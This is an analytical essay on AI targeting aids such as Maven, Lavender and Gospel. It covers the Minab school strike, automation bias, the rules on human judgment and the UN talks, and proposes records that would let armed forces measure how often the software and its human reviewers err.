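Better information was easy to find. The school had its own website, and a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and play markings. Unlike an incoming missile, the building was fixed in place, so the deadline came from the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Delaying the strike on one doubtful building by a day would have had some military disadvantage, but the earlier formula for the value of review would strongly favour checking the target again with a recent photograph.

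Civilian-harm specialists might have taken that look, though the officials could not say whether it would have been enough. An unnamed person said that since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these tools have caught some anomalies. That sounds useful, but the person did not say how many anomalies the tools miss. That number matters because staff who once wrongly expected such a check now have a reason to rely on it.

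In September 2026, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. They found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. These findings concern the care the United States took and do not establish how much Maven contributed.

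### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, Israel's army has used Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which searches data on people for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

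In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin and write that the claim of reviews lasting seconds "was likely incorrect". They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They don't say how long reviews did take. An officer who reported taking seconds could have described his own work accurately even if other units worked differently, so the public evidence doesn't settle how long reviews took across the army.

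The confidence level may matter more than review time. Suppose software lists 1,000 people as fighters and is right about 95% of them, so 50 are civilians. Commanders then accept a lower confidence level, which adds 2,000 people, of whom 80% are fighters. The longer list contains 2,550 fighters instead of 950, which is why a commander might choose it, but it also contains 450 civilians. If careful reviewers caught half of these mistakes, 225 civilians would remain, more than four times as many as on the shorter list with no review. These numbers are invented, but they show how a confidence level chosen weeks before a strike can affect the number of civilians on the list more than review on the day does.

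### A person's role and a person's intent

According to the officers, Lavender is meant to infer a person's role, which is a form of identity. It searches records collected over weeks or months for signs that someone belongs to an armed group, such as whom the person contacts. A role usually lasts much longer than a single encounter, and analysts can in principle check it against other records, whereas intent can change in seconds. A man whom the software correctly identifies as a fighter may be about to attack, surrender or go home, and his membership doesn't show which. The laws of war generally allow armies to attack enemy fighters who have not surrendered or been disabled by wounds, whatever they are doing at the time, so targeting software can be useful to an army without inferring intent.

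Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and suggest courses of action. He described a capability but gave no case in which a model was right. Helping an analyst think about an enemy's plans also differs from telling a crew, in the time it has to decide, whether an approaching aircraft will attack. No public account of Maven, Lavender or Gospel documents software doing the latter in combat.

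Ukraine's battlefield aids appear to be similar. Kahn and colleagues describe three of them, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, as software that combines and searches sensor data and makes recommendations.

### What the rules cover

The main US rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement was still US policy when Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a five-second minimum in 2026.

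The directive covers weapons, including software that finds or ranks targets as part of a weapon system. A separate planning program such as Maven isn't a weapon, and people order the strikes. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Maven's image recognition "a non-lethal application with lethal implications". A missile that flies to coordinates approved by a person can satisfy the directive even if a school is at those coordinates. The laws of war still require the attacker to verify the target, but the directive doesn't specify how much time, staff or independent information a reviewer of Maven's recommendations should have.

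American policy in 2026 has emphasized speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called on the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed". In March, his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted program and called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of how the services link their commands.

A supplier can also limit by contract how the military uses its AI. Maven's language functions have run on Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging that label in court. The term on autonomous weapons would not prevent the military from using Claude to rank targets for a person to approve.

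By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a voluntary declaration that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision aids as well as weapons, but nobody can enforce it.

The United Nations talks concern autonomous weapons, so they largely leave out aids that need a person's approval. In May 2025 their draft text directed states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which is people's tendency to rely too much on software. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for measures against unintended bias, including bias in data. Data bias can make software wrong because it was trained on unrepresentative examples, and it can occur with or without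 automation bias.

In September 2026 delegates were still discussing where to put the word "human" in a phrase about control and judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept "control and human judgment" because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply explicitly to both "control" and "judgment". It also asked states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias.

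The talks ended on 21 November without binding rules, so the wording on automation bias is not yet binding. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but any one country could block the proposal because decisions require consensus. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result.

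### Why the reports can't give an error rate

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to learning from use in war. In October 2026, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to hold back the Minab report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. The report would help explain one mistake, but a single case can't show how often such mistakes happen.

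Officials sometimes disagree about whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024, American air strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later, a senior official said AI had helped identify targets for those strikes. Central Command later "did not know" whether it had, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, which republished an investigation by The Independent. A spokesperson for the American operation in Iraq told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, that there was no indication that AI had been used.

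Even a complete list of mistaken strikes would not be enough, because it would leave out the recommendations that people rejected. The table shows two invented wars with the same number of strikes and the same number of mistakes.

| | Reviewers who rarely object | Reviewers who often object |
|---|---|---|
| Targets nominated by software | 13,020 | 14,170 |
| Rejected by reviewers, all correctly | 20 | 1,170 |
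| Struck | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Struck by mistake | 130 | 130 |
| Share of nominations that were wrong | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| Share of wrong nominations caught | 13% | 90% |

The software in the first war is good, and the review is nearly useless. In the second war, reviewers prevent most of the harm from software that is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong. The two wars need opposite remedies, but someone who saw only the strikes could not tell them apart.

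People also disagree about which strikes were mistakes. At Minab the building's use is clear, but even there the published death tolls range from more than 150 to more than 170. Whether a dead man belonged to an armed group is much harder to establish, particularly if the army and his family define membership differently. The officers who spoke to +972 said a manual check of several hundred people had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If the checkers used the same intelligence as the software, they would have confirmed some of its mistakes. A strike that kills many children is also far more likely to become known than one that destroys an empty warehouse.

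Armed forces could answer most of these questions with records like the following.

| What is missing | Record that would supply it |
|---|---|
| How often the software is wrong | A random sample of its nominations, including rejected ones, re-examined by independent analysts |
| How often reviewers catch mistakes or reject good targets | Each reviewer's decision and reason, compared with that re-examination |
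| How long review takes | The times at which each reviewer opened the file and decided |
| Whether reviewers had independent information | The sources each reviewer consulted, with their dates |
| How much depends on the accepted confidence level | The level in force on each date, and who set it |
| What the software misses | Targets that people found by other means and the software never nominated |
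| Harm after a strike | Civilian-harm assessments linked to the original nomination |

Maven's users validate labels and order strikes in the same program, so it could log much of this automatically. The re-examination would take more work but would be feasible. If about 2% of nominations were wrong, a random sample of about 750 would be enough to estimate the rate to within roughly one percentage point. The analysts should not know which nominations reviewers had accepted, and they need sources beyond the database behind the original nomination. With that database alone, they would have marked the school in Minab as a correct target. An armed force could publish the resulting rates without revealing any target's location.
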